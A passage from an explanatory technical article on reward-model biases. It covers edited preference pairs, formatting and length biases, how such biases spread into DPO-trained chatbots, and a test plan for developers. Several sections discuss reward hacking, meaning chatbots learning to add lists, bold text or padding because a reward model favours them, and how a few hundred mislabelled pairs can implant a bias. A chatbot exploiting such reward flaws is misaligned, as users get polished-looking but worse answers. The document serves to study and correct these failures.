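Reward models learn from comparisons, which changes how this failure works. Suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features $f_k$. The lead of response $y_1$ over response $y_2$ is

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\left[f_k(y_1) - f_k(y_2)\right].$$

If an edit changes only one feature, the other features cancel out when the reward model compares the two responses, so training on the pair doesn't change their weights. A classifier would instead be trained on the unedited features under both labels and would learn to disregard them.

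Edited pairs can still indirectly distort how a reward model scores other attributes. Suppose that in ordinary pairs the better answer has both the right number and clear reasoning, the worse answer has neither, and the better one wins 88% of the time. To fit these pairs, the reward model must make the two features worth 2 points together. A developer then adds edited pairs in which only the number is wrong and always labels the wrong version as the loser. Training raises the value of the right number to, say, 3 points, so the model must assign −1 to clear reasoning to keep fitting the ordinary pairs. In real answers the two features are less closely correlated, and pairs that differ only in reasoning would correct the error, but a dataset may contain few such pairs.

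Zhang and colleagues found a case in which correcting some biases came with an increase in another. They took responses that contained a format such as a list, removed the format, and recorded how often reward models preferred the formatted version. FsfairX preferred lists 68.5% of the time. After NCSOFT retrained it to reduce several other biases, it preferred them 84% of the time. With 200 pairs, this rise is well outside the margin of error. Another side effect went in the opposite direction, with the preference for bold text falling from 95.5% to 77.5%.

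Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that edited data can fail for lack of variety, but say they target particular biases and don't expect edits to improve a model in general. This is reasonable as long as someone checks the biases they didn't target. Results from Crome, which edits many quality attributes, are more encouraging because its largest gains came on unfamiliar test pairs.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular models and the order of answers.

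### From one judge and set of prompts to others

Zhang and colleagues gave the same edited pairs to seven preference models, so any difference in the results came from the models. FsfairX chose the version with emojis 15% of the time, ArmoRM 55%, GPT-4 Turbo 87% and Skywork-Critic 97%. Testing only one of them would have given a wrong estimate for most of the others.

Results can also fail to carry over between responses, even with the same judge and prompt. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two responses and suggest which features made a reward model score one higher. Another model then added each suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passed if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score. The researchers used these results to train the first model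 further, then tested it on 300 new response pairs. The table gives the results for FsfairX.

| Share of suggested features | GPT-4o | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Passed when added | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Passed when removed | 43.5% | 58.6% |
| Passed both tests | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Passed exactly one | 18.0% | 27.0% |

About a quarter of the trained explainer's suggested features that passed the test when added to a response failed when removed. An experimenter who had only added features would have accepted these too. A feature can fail one test because the rewriter changed something else, or because the feature's effect depends on the rest of the response. For example, the effect of confidence can depend on whether the response is correct.

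One of the published examples shows how a rewrite can change more than the intended feature. The prompt was "Why are waves always on land?", and the feature was whether the response asked which type of wave the user meant. Adding this question raised one response's score by 2.5 points, while removing a similar request from the other response lowered its score by only 0.3. But the added question replaced an irrelevant one about water waves on the moon, and deleting that may account for some of the 2.5 points.

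Next, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and identified six biases to correct, including padding, polished language, restating the user's details and assertive wording. They then retrained reward models much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had, using GPT-4o to add such features to the rejected responses. For comparison, they trained copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench tests whether reward models resist responses that exploit their weaknesses, and JudgeBiasBench tests for a range of biases.

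| Benchmark and reward model | Before | More ordinary data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RewardHackBench, RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RewardHackBench, Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| JudgeBiasBench, FsfairX | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| JudgeBiasBench, RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| JudgeBiasBench, Skywork | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

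Edited data gave the best result in every row. On RewardHackBench, however, adding ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of the improvement for every reward model, so the edits account for at most 40%. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B depended on the edits. Skywork, the strongest of the three at the start, gained almost nothing from them on either benchmark. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, rose or fell by less than two points.

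Training on edited data may have helped with features that nobody had edited. None of the six biases concerns faulty reasoning, yet on RewardHackBench's questions about broken reasoning, RM-Mistral-7B scored 84.3% after training on edited data and 79.3% after training on ordinary data. The percentages fit a set of 140 questions, so the difference is about seven. FsfairX gained a similar amount from the edited data, and Skywork gained nothing.

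These benchmarks change the prompts and responses but don't bring in new people to judge the edits, and there is little evidence on whether the results would hold with different judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single questions, but they note that longer conversations could be especially revealing for sycophancy, since an assistant's agreement may be pleasant at first but not after ten times.

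### From a reward model to a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues traced a formatting bias from training data into a reward model and then into chatbots. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those that contained the format under study. They then added edited pairs that showed the same response with and without bold text or a list, always labeling the formatted version as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted response in 200 test pairs for each format.

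| Edited pairs added | Bold text preferred | Lists preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

UltraFeedback supplied at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% of them is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% is at most about 500. Bharadwaj and colleagues used as few as 500 rewrites to reduce a bias. Edited pairs can create a bias as efficiently as they can remove one, and a few hundred wrong labels could do serious damage.

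The researchers then used the reward models to train chatbots. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train the chatbot to prefer the best. With all four reward models they tried, including the one trained without any added pairs, the chatbot used more bold text and more lists than before. Bold text increased more when the reward model had learned from extra bold examples.

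A simple calculation shows why selection amplifies a preference. Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's responses contain lists and that the reward model always scores a response with a list above one without. The chance that the best of five responses contains a list is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%,$$

while the worst contains one only if all five do, which happens 0.2% of the time. DPO therefore receives a very consistent lesson in favour of lists. If the chatbot then uses lists in half of its responses and the process starts again, the best of five will contain a list 97% of the time. Real reward models care about other things too, so the effect is weaker, but it still builds up in the same way.

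Zhang and colleagues saw this build-up when they trained in rounds. They used a version of Llama 3 8B that initially produced less formatting, and a reward model trained with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. Three rounds of DPO, with fresh responses each round, produced much more formatting than one round on the same total of 60,000 prompts. The first round alone, on 20,000 prompts, had about as much effect as that single round. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that also generates new responses throughout training, also produced more formatting than the single round of DPO.

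The preference rate in edited pairs does not fully predict how far a chatbot will shift. If a reward model gives bold text a bonus of 0.01 points, it will choose the bold version of otherwise identical responses every time. But when five different responses vary by a point or more in quality, that bonus will rarely decide which one wins. To anticipate the effect of training, experimenters should therefore report the average score difference and compare it with the usual spread of scores among responses to one prompt. The shift also depends on how easily the chatbot can produce the feature. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can add bold text much more easily than it can improve an answer.

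Deleting formatted examples is a poor solution. In a separate experiment, this discarded 57% of the pairs and left the reward model less accurate on RewardBench. RewardBench scores do not show what a chatbot will learn, and Bharadwaj and colleagues call the benchmark a coarse measure of usefulness in later training.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used a reward model to steer a language model towards good responses that the reward model scored too low and bad ones that it scored too high, rather than starting from a list of attributes. They added these responses to the training data with corrected labels. The new reward model was more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. They also used it to train chatbots with DPO or PPO.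 According to automatic measures, these chatbots were slightly less harmful and equally readable, although DPO made their responses a little less varied.

### A test plan

A developer who has trained a reward model on edited pairs to stop it from rewarding padding can use four tests to see how far the correction generalizes. Each test should compare the original reward model, the corrected one, and a copy of the original trained on the same number of extra ordinary pairs.

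Before training, the developer makes edited pairs for several attributes and holds some out for testing, such as jargon, lists and confidence. The test also needs forms of padding missing from the training set. If the training edits only repeated points, for example, the test might add long introductions. For every attribute, the developer compares the reward model's preference rate with people's, since a correction can also go too far.

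The developer collects human choices between unedited responses, called natural pairs, and separates pairs in which people preferred the longer answer from those in which they preferred the shorter one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) divides benchmark pairs this way. The invented figures below show why the division helps.

| Invented data | Pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
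|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer | 700 | 90% | 85% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 300 | 50% | 62% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 78% | 78% |

Overall accuracy has barely changed, but the reward model now depends less on length. Improving accuracy on one group often lowers it on the other, so the developer should decide in advance how large a drop is acceptable.

In a follow-up test, people who took no part in the original study judge new edited pairs, made from prompts on other subjects and from longer conversations. With 194 decided judgements from each panel, the margin of error for the difference between their preference rates is about 10 percentage points either way. The developer must also keep the new choices out of any further adjustment. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, adapts a reward model to each new dataset using the responses and their scores but not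 the record of which response people preferred.

A policy is the chatbot that the reward model helps to train. The developer trains one policy with each of the three reward models, using the same starting point, prompts and number of steps. A program counts words, lists and bold text in the chatbots' answers to new questions, and people compare the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Specialists also check whether the shorter answers leave out facts, because a chatbot can avoid padding by omitting explanations. The developer should repeat the counts after every round of training, since a bias too small to notice after one round may be obvious after three.
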